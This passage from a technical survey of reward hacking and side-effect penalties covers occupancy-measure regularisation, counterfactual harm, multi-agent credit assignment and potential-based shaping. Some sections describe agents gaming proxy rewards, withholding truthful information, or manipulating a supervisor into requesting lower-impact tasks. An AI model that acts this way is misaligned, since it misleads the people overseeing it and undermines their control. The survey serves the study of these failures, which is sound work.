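One definition of a proxy reward starts from a base policy, such as a model of how people drive. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits. In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The proxy is the average speed, and the true reward is minus the total commuting time. The two correlate in ordinary traffic, but an agent that pursues speed alone may bring about situations in which they don't.

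To prevent this, the researchers penalise the agent for visiting different situations from the base policy. They describe a policy π by its occupancy measure:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · expected sum over t of γᵗ · [1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, otherwise 0]

A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time that an agent following it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting less. The agent maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of the divergence between its occupancy measure and the base policy's.

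Designers who train language models from human feedback usually penalise differences in action probabilities instead. An example shows why that can go wrong. A car drives for 100 steps, and at the first step the base policy takes a dangerous cliff road 1% of the time. One new policy always takes the cliff road and then drives exactly as the base policy would there. Another follows the same routes as the base policy but always brakes to slow down, whereas the base policy brakes half the time and eases off the accelerator half the time, with the same result.

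The table measures both kinds of difference with the KL divergence, without discounting. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities under the new and base policies.

| New policy | Difference in action probabilities, average per step | Difference in visited states |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cliff road | 0.05 | 4.56 |
| Always brakes | 0.69 | 0 |

A penalty on action probabilities penalizes the harmless habit about 15 times as much as the cliff road, whatever the penalty's weight. The cliff road requires only one unusual decision, but that decision determines where the car spends the other 99 steps. If the comparison covers actions as well as states, the figures in the last column become 4.61 for the cliff road and 0.69 for the harmless habit, so the cliff road still receives a much larger penalty.

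Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different divergence, χ² (chi-squared), which is the average of (p/q − 1)² over the situations the base policy visits. They use it to prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. If r is the correlation between the two rewards, and the gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, the limit is

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] ÷ r

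The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving from the base policy's situations to the new policy's can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². The proxy gain is therefore at most r times the true gain plus √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging this gives the limit.

With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the true reward improves by at least (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. For the policy that always takes the cliff road, χ² is 99, so the proxy gain would have to exceed about 6 standard deviations for the limit to guarantee any improvement.

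The KL divergence protects less well than √χ² against proxy errors in rare states. If the base policy spends a millionth of its time in some state, the proxy can be wrong there by hundreds of standard deviations and still correlate well overall. A policy that always stays in that state has a KL divergence of only 13.8 from the base policy, while √χ² is about 1,000, which is large enough to offset such an error.

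The researchers tested these penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained from human feedback. In all four, training on the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the base policy. Since they couldn't calculate occupancy measures directly, they trained a second network to tell apart the situations the two policies visited and used it to estimate the divergence. Penalties on visited situations gave a better true reward in every environment. In some, it was hard to tune a penalty on action probabilities to prevent reward hacking and still allow real improvement. The χ² penalty was less sensitive to its weight than the KL penalty and often did better.

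In chaotic worlds, this method has the same advantage as the proposal to compare probabilities. It doesn't matter if it rains on different days, as long as it rains equally often. But the agent can't do anything that the base policy never does, because that would make χ² infinite. The agent therefore has little room to improve on a timid or incompetent base policy. A careless base policy is also a problem, because the method treats the damage it usually does as acceptable.

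The guarantee also depends on the correlation, which the designer can't measure without knowing the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* criticises the method for training against one fixed proxy, which gives no strong guarantee for other proxies. It instead looks for policies that are robust to a class of proxies.

The base policy describes what someone does, but Laidlaw and colleagues also judge the agent against it, because they count doing worse than this policy as reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that the designer is free to choose the base policy. If it is an excellent driver, an agent can do worse without causing damage. A single reference point also can't show whether the agent fell slightly short or caused a disaster.

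### Harm compared with a default action

The same choice arises in attempts to define harm. Many philosophers hold that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula, but they compare the action with a default action that the user of the formula picks, which need not be doing nothing. The harm of an action is

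average of max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action)

The average is over what might have happened under the default action, given what actually happened. Benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped.

Their example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0. The last column of the table applies their model to a different default.

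| | Survival rate | Benefit, compared with no treatment | Harm, compared with no treatment | Harm, compared with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Both treatments save 80% of patients, but treatment 2 kills the 20% who are allergic to it, half of whom would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues therefore say treatment 2 is more harmful, even though an agent that maximises survival would be indifferent between the two.

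Benefit minus harm is 0.30 for both treatments, which equals the rise in the survival rate. The default doesn't affect how benefit minus harm ranks the actions, as with a difference reward. Harm alone counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, so changing the default can change which action ranks best, as with a side-effect penalty.

Richens and colleagues multiply the harm by a weight and subtract it from the utility. They tested this on a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day when harm carried no extra weight and 17.3 mg when the weight was 100. A dose that gave up 2% of the average improvement reduced the harm by 90%. Zero is an obvious default here, but the method also needs a causal model and a measure of the patient's wellbeing, and a side-effect penalty is meant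 to work without such a measure.

Their golf-clubs example shows how the measured harm depends on the default when the default isn't obvious. Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that would be worth 1 to him. If the default is that she keeps them, she has done him no harm. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them, the default is that she hands them over, and the harm is 1. Alice's action and Bob's outcome are the same in both cases. Only her obligation differs, so the default here expresses what ought to happen.

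Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern criticised this approach. According to Richens and colleagues, one objection the three raised is that a default based on norms makes accepted practice harmless by definition. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who follows them does no harm by this definition, even if the patient dies of an allergic reaction.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and using it doesn't imply moral approval. Any action is harmless compared with itself, just as any drug has no effect compared with itself. One should compare the drug with no treatment to find out whether it harmed the patient, and compare a doctor's decision to give no treatment with the guidelines to find out whether it was negligent. This answers the objection to the formula but leaves the choice of default to whoever asks the question,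 and Richens and colleagues say they offer no general method for making it. Someone therefore has to choose the default before an agent can act on the penalty.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern replace the default action with a default level of wellbeing. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes their wellbeing to fall below that level and another action could have led to a better result. Richens and colleagues respond with a second version of the golf-clubs story, in which Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice, who has no obligation to give Bob her clubs, keeps them, and Eve robs him.

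Eve's robbery counts as harm only if the default level is higher than Bob's wellbeing after being robbed. But with a default that high, Alice also harms Bob by keeping her golf clubs, because he would have been better off with them. Richens and colleagues consider this wrong, since she merely failed to help him. Under their own formula, Alice does no harm if her default action is to keep the clubs, but they chose that default only because they had already decided that she owed Bob nothing.

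## What if several agents cause or prevent the same outcome?

When several agents determine an outcome together, removing them one at a time can leave each with no credit for a job they did or no blame for damage they caused. Researchers have tried adding imagined teammates and averaging over every possible subset of the team. Both methods solve part of the problem, but they can still reward agents for actions that lower the team reward. An agent's credit or blame also depends on whether the baseline lets the other agents react to the change in the team, which matters most when those agents are people.

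### Two robots for a one-robot job

Suppose a job is worth 12 to the team and needs one robot, but two robots do it. If either had done nothing, the other would still have finished the job. Each robot's difference reward is therefore 12 − 12 = 0, although the team earned 12.

A difference reward of 0 is a poor description of who did the work, but a good incentive. Suppose each robot could instead do a small job of its own, worth 1. If one robot switches, the team reward rises from 12 to 13 and that robot's difference reward rises from 0 to 1. But both robots have the same reason to switch. If both do, the team earns only 2, and both then have a reason to switch back. Robots that learn at the same pace may switch back and forth together several times before chance leads them to different jobs.

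Under the difference reward that Moghaddasi used in the wildfire simulator, a crew gets no credit for treating the same cells in the same way as a teammate. Training still went well, so withholding credit for duplicated work did no visible harm there.

In the corresponding case for side-effect penalties, two robots push past a vase at the same moment, and either push alone would break it. The vase would still have broken if one robot had done nothing, so neither gets a penalty when each is compared with its own inaction. Suppose the vase is worth 12 and pushing past it saves each robot time worth 1. The total is −10 if both push, −11 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If both are pushing, either robot would lose 1 by stopping alone, even though the total would be 10 higher if both stopped.

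A baseline that removes one agent at a time can also count the same damage twice. If it takes two robots to knock over a cabinet worth 12, removing either one would have saved it, so each robot gets the full penalty of 12, for a total of 24. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study side effects that robots cause jointly.

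### Two robots for a three-robot job

Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, describe a large table that takes at least three robots to move. If only two robots lift, the table doesn't move and the team earns nothing. The team would also earn nothing without one of them, so each robot's difference reward is zero. A robot that didn't lift would get zero too, so neither learns that lifting was right.

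Researchers call such tasks tightly coupled, and random exploration rarely solves them. If each of three robots lifts in 10% of steps, all three lift together in one step out of 1,000. If the table needed six robots, all six would lift together in one step out of a million.

### Adding copies of the agent

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, reversed the comparison. Instead of removing the agent, they added n imaginary copies of it that do the same thing:

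D++(n) = [G(with n extra copies of agent i) − G] ÷ n

Suppose moving the table is worth 12. A robot that lifts alone needs two copies to succeed, so it earns 12 ÷ 2 = 6. If two robots are lifting, one copy is enough and each earns 12. Dividing by the number of copies makes the reward rise as the team gets closer to success.

Once three robots are lifting, further copies add nothing and D++ falls to zero. The method therefore combines it with the ordinary difference reward D:

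1. Calculate D, and D++ with one copy fewer than the number of agents in the team.
2. If D++ is no higher than D, give the agent D.
3. Otherwise, add copies one at a time, and give the agent the first D++ that is higher than the one before it (zero copies count as zero).
4. If D++ never rises, give the agent D.

The researchers tested this on simulated robots that explore a plane and observe points of interest. A point counted only if enough robots observed it. In two tests, 12 identical robots had 10 points to observe, each needing three or six observers. In two others, nine robots of different types had 15 points to observe, each needing a particular mix of types. Each robot had a population of neural networks, and the training program mutated them, tried them in random teams and kept the best.

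D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference reward. When points needed more observers or several types of observer, robots could still learn high-scoring behaviour with D++ but struggled to learn with the other two rewards.

Later researchers questioned whether the result holds for mixed teams. If a point needs a camera, a drill and a radio, a robot with a camera gains nothing from imagining more robots with cameras. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer found that robots that imagined copies of themselves failed to coordinate in such teams. They instead had robots learn which types of imagined partner tended to produce a reward. This method did over 40% better than picking types at random, and it worked with up to 15 types.

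Under D++, the reward is no longer factored. A robot that lifts the table alone earns 6, while a small job worth 1 to the team earns it only 1, so it will stay at the table even though the team loses 1. Staying is worthwhile only if partners are likely to come.

Zerbel and Tumer illustrate this with robots that must watch every side of a building, which takes six robots for a hexagonal building and three for a triangular one. If the hexagon is worth 30 and the triangle 10, a lone robot earns 30 ÷ 5 = 6 at the hexagon and 10 ÷ 2 = 5 at the triangle, so it prefers the hexagon. But if each missing partner has a 10% chance of turning up, the triangle is 1,000 times more likely to get full coverage, so dividing by n corrects far too weakly for the number of missing partners.

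Zerbel and Tumer's remedy is a supervisor that chooses the imagined partners. At the hexagon, it suggests partners that do nothing, which makes the extra reward zero, and at the triangle it suggests capable ones. They report that teams settled on the desired behaviour more reliably, but the supervisor has to know in advance which joint actions are worth learning.

Tight coupling is still an active problem. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) uses an exploration bonus instead of imagined partners. The bonus compares how well an agent's current observation fits its teammates' observations with how well its previous one would have fitted, so the baseline is an agent that stayed as it was for one step. Agents with this bonus earned substantially more reward than agents rewarded only for the novelty of their own observations.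 The reason is less clear, because the formula favours observations that fit the teammates', but the printed algorithm reverses the sign before applying the bonus.

### Averaging over every order of arrival

Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a joint result in 1953. Imagine that the agents join the team one by one, and credit each with the change in the team reward when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

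φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, S is any group that doesn't include agent i, and v(S) is what that group would earn. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i.

If two robots do a job that needs only one, the first to join gets 12 and the second gets nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 6. If moving the table takes three robots, the last to join gets 12 and the others get nothing. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 4.

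| Robots needed and working | Team reward | Difference reward for each | D++ method for each | Shapley value for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One needed, two working | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Three needed, one working | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Three needed, two working | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Three needed, three working | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

When the default action is to do nothing, Shapley values always add up to what the team earned. This removes the double counting, but it also leaves nothing to share until the table moves, so Shapley values don't help robots that are waiting for a partner.

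A fair share can also be a bad incentive. If one of the two robots on the one-robot job leaves for the small job worth 1, the team reward rises from 12 to 13, but that robot's Shapley value falls from 6 to 1. A robot rewarded by its Shapley value therefore earns more by staying and duplicating its teammate's work.

The same property helps with the vase. If both robots push, the total is −10 and each robot's Shapley value is −5. A robot that stops gets 0, so it gains by stopping even while the other pushes. The other robot would then get −11 for pushing alone, so it stops too.

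The calculation is computationally demanding because it covers every subset of the team. A team of three agents has eight subsets and a team of 20 has over a million, while difference rewards need only one extra calculation per agent. Li and colleagues cite this smaller number of calculations as an advantage of removing a single agent from their teams of language models.

### What absent agents do

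To calculate v(S), the designer has to decide what the agents outside S do. They might stand still, leave the room or follow some default policy. The Shapley value therefore still needs a default action, and this default affects the result more than it does in a difference reward.

Changing agent i's own default only shifts all its credits by the same amount, as in a difference reward, but changing its teammates' defaults can change which action earns it the most. In the earlier example, suppose robot B is working on the big job, which needs only one robot. If B's default is to do nothing, robot A's Shapley value is 6 for joining B and 1 for doing the small job. If B's default is to do the big job, A gets 0 for joining and still gets 1 for the small job, so it now prefers the small job.

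In the second case, A's Shapley value equals its difference reward. The two are equal whenever the teammates' defaults match what they actually do, because removing the teammates then changes nothing. A difference reward can therefore be seen as a Shapley value in which only the agent being judged is ever removed.

### Dividing credit among one agent's actions

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply the same idea to a single agent. The players who share the credit are its successive actions, and an absent action is one that a baseline policy has replaced. The researchers set four requirements for such credit:

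- An action that did not cause the outcome gets no credit.
- An action that did cause it gets some.
- An action gets more credit when the baseline it is compared with is more probable.
- With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

They prove that their credits meet all four. To estimate them, the program reruns an episode with a random subset of actions replaced. The rerun reuses the recorded events while its state and action match the original, and draws new events after they diverge. Each rerun contributes to the credit of every action, so the program doesn't have to work through every subset.

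In a small grid-world experiment, the choice of baseline changes which steps get credit. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline is random actions, all steps get similar credit because each is necessary, although the credit tapers off after the door. The other baseline is a policy that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls. It makes the same moves as the agent once the door is open, so those moves get almost no credit. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the earlier steps that this policy would have got wrong.

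In training, the baseline is the agent's own current policy. The credits in an episode then add up to the episode's return minus the return of a rerun in which the same policy resamples every action. These returns are equal on average, so the total credit averages zero however good the policy is. This contradicts the paper's claim that a policy maximises the total credit exactly when it maximises the return. The claim holds for a fixed reference policy, whose average return doesn't change as the agent learns. As with the aristocrat utility, credit relative to the agent's own behaviour may be useful for updating the policy, but it can't measure how good the policy is.

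Li, Lee and Bareinboim compared their method with ten others. In one 100-step task, the first action determines whether the reward depends on the last action or on a coin flip. Several other methods did as well or better without added noise. With noisy rewards, the new method beat all of them, because the original run and the rerun share much of the noise, which cancels out.

The second task resembles the heavy table, with actions in place of robots. An agent must make the correct move 5 to 25 times in a row to earn a reward of 1, and at every step it can instead take a shortcut that ends the episode with about half that reward. All methods started with a recording of one perfect run. Only the new method still worked beyond 10 steps, and only when it also trained more often on the stretches that received the most credit. It did worse on the longest chains because a rerun with several replaced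 actions almost never reaches the end. It learned from fewer episodes, but each episode needed 16 reruns, so it did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

### Whether teammates may react

None of these comparisons specifies what the other agents do after the change. Suppose robot A could have unlocked a door but didn't. If it had, robot B would have noticed, walked through and delivered a parcel worth 10. Unlocking the door is worth 10 if the comparison lets B react, but nothing if it holds B's actions fixed.

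Triantafyllou and colleagues divide such a total effect into a part that passes through later actions and a part that passes through the state of the world. Adding up the two parts, each measured alone, doesn't work here. If B walks to a door that is still locked, the team earns nothing, and the same is true if the door is open but B stays put. Their formula therefore measures the second part differently:

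total effect = effect through agents alone − effect of undoing the change in the state while the agents keep their new actions

For the door, the first term is 0. Locking the door again while B still walks towards it would lose 10, so the second term is −10 and the total is 0 − (−10) = 10.

The formula attributes all 10 to the state of the door. One could equally start with the open door and then add B's reaction, which would attribute all 10 to B's reaction. For the sepsis patient whose treatment failed, reversing the order could also change the split between later decisions and the patient's condition.

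The researchers then use the Shapley value to divide among the agents the part of the effect that passes through later actions. In the sepsis case, the AI's later responses account for about 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19.1%. If we judge that the clinician should have foreseen the patient's response but not the AI's, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame.

To test the division, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The effects through the clinician alone and the AI alone often didn't add up to their joint effect, with gaps of up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always did. The clinician's share fell as its trust in the AI rose, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. These figures all depend on an assumption, which data alone can't confirm,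 about how chance would have affected the same patient under another treatment.

Another of their experiments shows an odd consequence of how the measure treats absent agents. A language model acts as a planner, giving instructions to two robots that deliver objects. When one robot picks up the wrong object, the planner sends that robot to a different destination. The planner still gets no share of the effect, because only the robots act on the world directly. The measure would likewise assign no influence to a manager who works entirely through orders.

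Difference rewards normally hold teammates' current actions fixed, as in Wolpert and Tumer's edited records and Moghaddasi's one-step replays. The longer replays used to evaluate the critics fix those actions for one step and then let every agent react. *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic* (Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer, 2025), by contrast, also credits agents for the actions of teammates they influenced.

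Side-effect penalties normally treat other agents as part of the environment, so those agents react as the designer's model predicts. A one-step comparison gives them hardly any time to react. With inaction rollouts or the initial inaction baseline, their reactions can account for much of the difference between the two worlds being compared.

### When the others are people

People often step in when a machine stops. Suppose a robot washes the dishes, and its owner would have washed them otherwise. If the baseline holds the owner's actions fixed, the robot gets full credit for the clean dishes. If the baseline lets the owner react, the dishes get washed with or without the robot, so it gets no credit unless the team reward also counts the half hour the owner saved.

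If a penalty counts people's reactions to the agent, the agent has a reason to control how people react. Suppose a robot could truthfully tell the owner of a vase that it is a worthless copy, and the owner would then throw it away. In the baseline, the robot says nothing and the vase stays on its shelf, so the robot can avoid the penalty by withholding the information. A comment on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* objects that penalising every departure from what would have happened without the agent "basically locks us into a particular world-history".

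Ignoring people's reactions creates a loophole instead. A robot whose path is blocked by a vase could hand a child a hammer. If the penalty treats whatever the child does next as the child's own doing, the robot receives no penalty when the child breaks the vase.

A designer might count only the reactions the agent could have foreseen, as in the clinician example. This would close the hammer loophole. But the robot could also foresee that the owner would throw away a worthless vase, so it would still have a reason to keep quiet. The rule would also exempt fewer reactions as agents got better at predicting people.

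The agent may even gain by influencing what people ask of it. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes a supervisor whom the agent could manipulate. Most penalties with the stepwise inaction baseline probably wouldn't avoid this problem, according to a reply to a reader who had suggested they would. In the baseline, the supervisor still requests a task with a large impact, but the inactive agent ignores the request. The agent would therefore incur a large penalty for carrying out the task, which it could avoid by persuading the supervisor to request a task with a smaller impact.

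## What can credit assignment and side-effect avoidance take from each other?

The two fields use nearly the same baselines, so methods from one can be used in the other. Methods from credit assignment can help side-effect research divide blame and remove the effect of chance. Inaction rollouts, which come from side-effect research, would fix the main fault of one-step difference rewards. Few researchers have tried these combinations, so small calculations must replace many of the missing experiments.

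| What happens in the baseline | Credit assignment | Side-effect penalties |
|---|---|---|
| A default action replaces only the latest action | One-step difference reward | Stepwise inaction |
| The agent does nothing from now on | The others' future return without the agent | Inaction rollout |
| The agent never acted | Whole-episode difference reward | Initial inaction |
| The agent behaves as usual | Policy average | Learned default policy |
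| The world stays as it was at the start | None | Starting state |

The last row has no counterpart because the team's score at the start is the same whatever the agents do later, so subtracting it would remove no noise.

A more important difference is that in credit assignment the designer knows the score and wants the agents to raise it, while a side-effect penalty is meant to protect things that no score includes, so it has to treat change itself as bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for every kilogram of waste. If one process releases 10 kg of toxic waste and another releases 15 kg of oxygen, the controller prefers the toxic process. A difference reward would rank the two correctly, but only because someone had already assigned a value to each kind of waste.

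### Dividing blame among robots

The clearest published transfer is RECON, Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method for side effects that robots cause jointly. In one of their examples, each warehouse robot does its own job well, but several carry large shelves through the same narrow corridor and block it for people.

Each robot first plans its own task, ignoring side effects. A central program then works out the joint penalty for these plans and divides it among the robots. Each robot plans again with its share of the penalty. The task has strict priority, so robots reduce side effects only as far as the task allows.

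To divide the penalty, RECON looks at counterfactual neighbours. These are states that differ from the actual one only in features that can cause the side effect and that the robot controls, such as the size of its shelf. The robot's position stays the same, as does everything about the other robots. RECON considers only neighbours that the robots could have reached from the start. The blame for robot i is

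bᵢ = ½ · (P_max + ε + P − P_best,i)

Bᵢ = P · bᵢ ÷ (sum of b over all robots)

Here P is the joint penalty in the actual state, P_max is the highest joint penalty possible, and P_best,i is the lowest penalty among robot i's neighbours. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A robot that could have done more to lower the penalty gets a larger share of it, and the shares always add up to P.

This addresses both problems from the earlier two-robot examples, where one push breaks the vase but knocking over the cabinet takes two. In the table, pushing is the feature each robot controls, every penalty is 12, and ε is ignored.

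| Case | Difference from not pushing | RECON | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both push past the vase | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Only the first robot pushes past the vase | 12 and 0 | 8 and 4 | 12 and 0 |
| Both push over the cabinet | 12 and 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |

RECON needs far fewer calculations than the Shapley value, but in the second row it assigns blame to a robot that did nothing. This happens because P_max gives every robot a large share of the blame, whatever the robot did. If a robot's neighbours include its actual state, its b lies between half of P_max and P_max, so no robot can get more than about twice the blame of another. In a team of 25, the only robot that could have prevented the worst possible penalty gets about 8% of the blame, and each of the other 24 gets about 4%.

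Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five maps for each:

- underwater robots that carry chemical samples past coral
- kitchen robots that have to keep food away from garbage bins
- warehouse robots that carry shelves through corridors.

The penalties RECON computes cover only the robots' original plans. Two further versions therefore train a model to predict penalties in other situations, and one of them also learns from the counterfactual neighbours. All three versions caused fewer side effects than the difference reward across various team sizes, although only half of the robots in each team changed their plans. With 100 robots, RECON took somewhat longer than the difference reward: 4.0 minutes versus 2.9 for the coral task, 205 versus 174 for the kitchen, and 12.4 versus 10.0 for the warehouse.

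They also ran the coral task on two real robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The table shows how often the robots were in a state with a side effect.

| Method | States with a side effect |
|---|---|
| No attempt to avoid side effects | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Reward for considering the other robot | 46.8% |
| RECON with a learned model and counterfactual data | 10.3% |

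The difference reward barely helped, but this may be due to its baseline. The experiment's version compares the actual penalty with the highest one the robot could have caused, whereas RECON compares it with the lowest. A robot that carries the most harmful sample past the coral might get a penalty of 10. With the highest penalty as the baseline, its blame is 10 − 10 = 0. If it takes a detour, its blame is 0 − 0 = 0, so it has no reason to take one. With "carry nothing" as the default, its blame would be 10 near the coral and 0 on the detour. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about difference rewards with a more usual default.

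RECON also starts from a known score, since it needs a model of the side effects and their penalties, which the designer must write or learn from human feedback. It therefore solves a credit assignment problem about damage, but leaves open how to protect things nobody thought to include. Because it gives the task strict priority, a robot will still break a vase if every way around it is longer, unless the designer allows some slack.

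### Potential functions in both fields

Researchers in both fields use potential functions, which assign a number Φ to every state. The agent gets an extra reward of

γ · Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

for each step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such a reward never changes which policy is best. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can do so in some environments, unless one assumes more about the environment. Devlin and colleagues recount a well-known failure, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for each moment it stayed upright. The cyclist rode in circles and never reached its destination. With a potential function, the rewards around a circle cancel.

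Devlin and colleagues used the baseline of a difference reward, the team's score without agent i, as the potential Φ. In the three-step fire example, the potential is −1 for a small fire and −4 for a large one, so a crew that lets the fire grow loses 3 immediately. The designer sets the potential to zero at the end, so the extra rewards add up to 1 whichever plan the crew follows, and the ranking of the plans stays correct.

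Devlin and colleagues tested this method in a beach version of the bar problem, with 100 agents and five sections of beach. The method beat the plain team reward. A hand-written potential did better than the method when agents moved once a day, but worse when they moved five times. They also added hand-written potentials to ordinary difference rewards. This combination gave the best results overall, with learning up to 23.8 times faster in one task and a score 196% higher in another.

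The two combinations preserve different equilibria. Using the baseline as a potential preserves those of the original task. Adding a potential to a difference reward preserves the equilibria of the difference reward, which may already differ from the original ones. Devlin and colleagues infer from the 1999 theorem that they must differ in some cases, and the three-step fire is an example.

In side-effect avoidance, *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proposed the refundable penalty from the door example. The penalty has the form of a potential, with the distance from the baseline in place of Φ, but it differs in what happens at the end. Suppose a vase counts for 12 and a shortcut through it saves time worth 1.

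| Final step | Penalty for the vase | Refund at the end | Total for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer resets the potential to zero | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| The final distance still counts | 12 | 0 | −11 |

Resetting the potential guarantees that the best policy stays the same. This is useful for a team with a correct score, because the extra reward should only help the agents learn. But when the score leaves out the vase, the best policy breaks it, so a side-effect penalty works only if it changes which policy is best.

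Discounting can bring the problem back. After T steps, the final distance is multiplied by γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, the vase counts for 4.4 after 100 steps and 0.08 after 500, so a long-running agent would take the shortcut.

Another option is to make impact a separate objective from the task reward. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) derive a potential-based impact score from the state of the environment. The agent first tries to keep this score above a threshold and then maximises the task reward. It can therefore give up task reward to avoid damage, which a potential inside the task reward could never make it do. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) proved in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* that adding potentials to existing objectives doesn't change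 the best available trade-offs between them, so potentials alone can't make protecting vases an objective if the existing objectives leave it out.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) report in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* that, during learning, the agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful because it rated the risk of crossing the threshold as too high. They replaced the threshold with a curve that turns a gain of 3 into 1.4 and a loss of 3 into −19. Their agent learned faster on three of four tasks and performed equally well in the end.

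### Separating the agent's effect from chance

Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator reduces noise in the difference reward by replaying a moment under the same random events. Side-effect penalties would benefit even more from this. Chance raises a difference reward as often as it lowers it, so its effect averages out. But a side-effect penalty measures the distance between the actual and counterfactual worlds, which is never negative, so any difference caused by chance adds to the penalty.

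Suppose a cat knocks over a vase on 10% of days, unless the robot moves the vase to a wobbly table, which raises the chance to 15%. The vase has a weight of 12 in the penalty. The results table shows the average of a penalty that counts all changes.

| What the robot does | Separate random events | Shared random events |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase alone | 2.16 | 0 |
| Moves it to the wobbly table | 2.64 | 0.60 |
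| Locks the cat out | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With separate events, the robot interferes by locking out the cat to lower its penalty. Leaving the vase alone is best when the events are shared. Krakovna and colleagues recommend shared events for their future-task method, but using them for side-effect penalties in general is only a proposal, and it fails in chaotic worlds.

Moghaddasi also describes CLEAN, a 2014 method in which agents always take the best action they know and try alternatives only in a calculation, so that their experiments don't create noise for their teammates. It might suit side effects too, because an agent could learn how bad it is to break a vase without breaking one. Nobody needs to list the fragile objects in advance, but the agent needs a model that predicts the damage. This use is also only a proposal.

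### When the agent's habits become the baseline

The policy average has the least noise of any baseline in a difference reward, so it might seem a good choice for a penalty. The penalty would then be the average distance between what happened to the vase and what usually happens to it under the agent's current policy.

| How often the agent breaks the vase | Penalty for breaking it | Penalty for sparing it, if all changes count | Penalty for sparing it, if only losses count |
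|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 95% of the time | 0.6 | 11.4 | 0 |

If all changes count, an agent that usually breaks the vase is penalized more for sparing it than for breaking it. If only losses count, sparing the vase brings no penalty, but the same agent is penalized just 0.6 for breaking it, less than the 1 it gains from the shortcut. An agent trained first on the task reward alone would already have this habit when the penalty was added, so the penalty would come too late to prevent it. Fixing the reference policy before training, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, stops that policy from changing with the agent's habits.

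Using average behaviour as a gradient baseline is safer, and researchers have tried it with penalties for language-model agents. In *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), an agent attempts the same task several times. A set of rules subtracts points for bad actions, such as running a destructive command, and each attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average. If two of four attempts lose 1 point for breaking a rule, they each get a credit of −0.5 and the other two each get 0.5. The agent can therefore learn from the penalty even when all four attempts fail at the task.

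If all four attempts break the rule, however, every credit is zero and the agent learns nothing from the penalty. The goal hasn't changed, but the harmful habit persists until an attempt follows the rule. Li and Shi add a few scripted examples of good behaviour early in training, which makes that more likely.

On a set of command-line tasks, their method cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. When they trained on the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. These penalties cover only harms that the designer can write rules for, so they don't replace a general side-effect penalty.

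### Rollouts for late contributions

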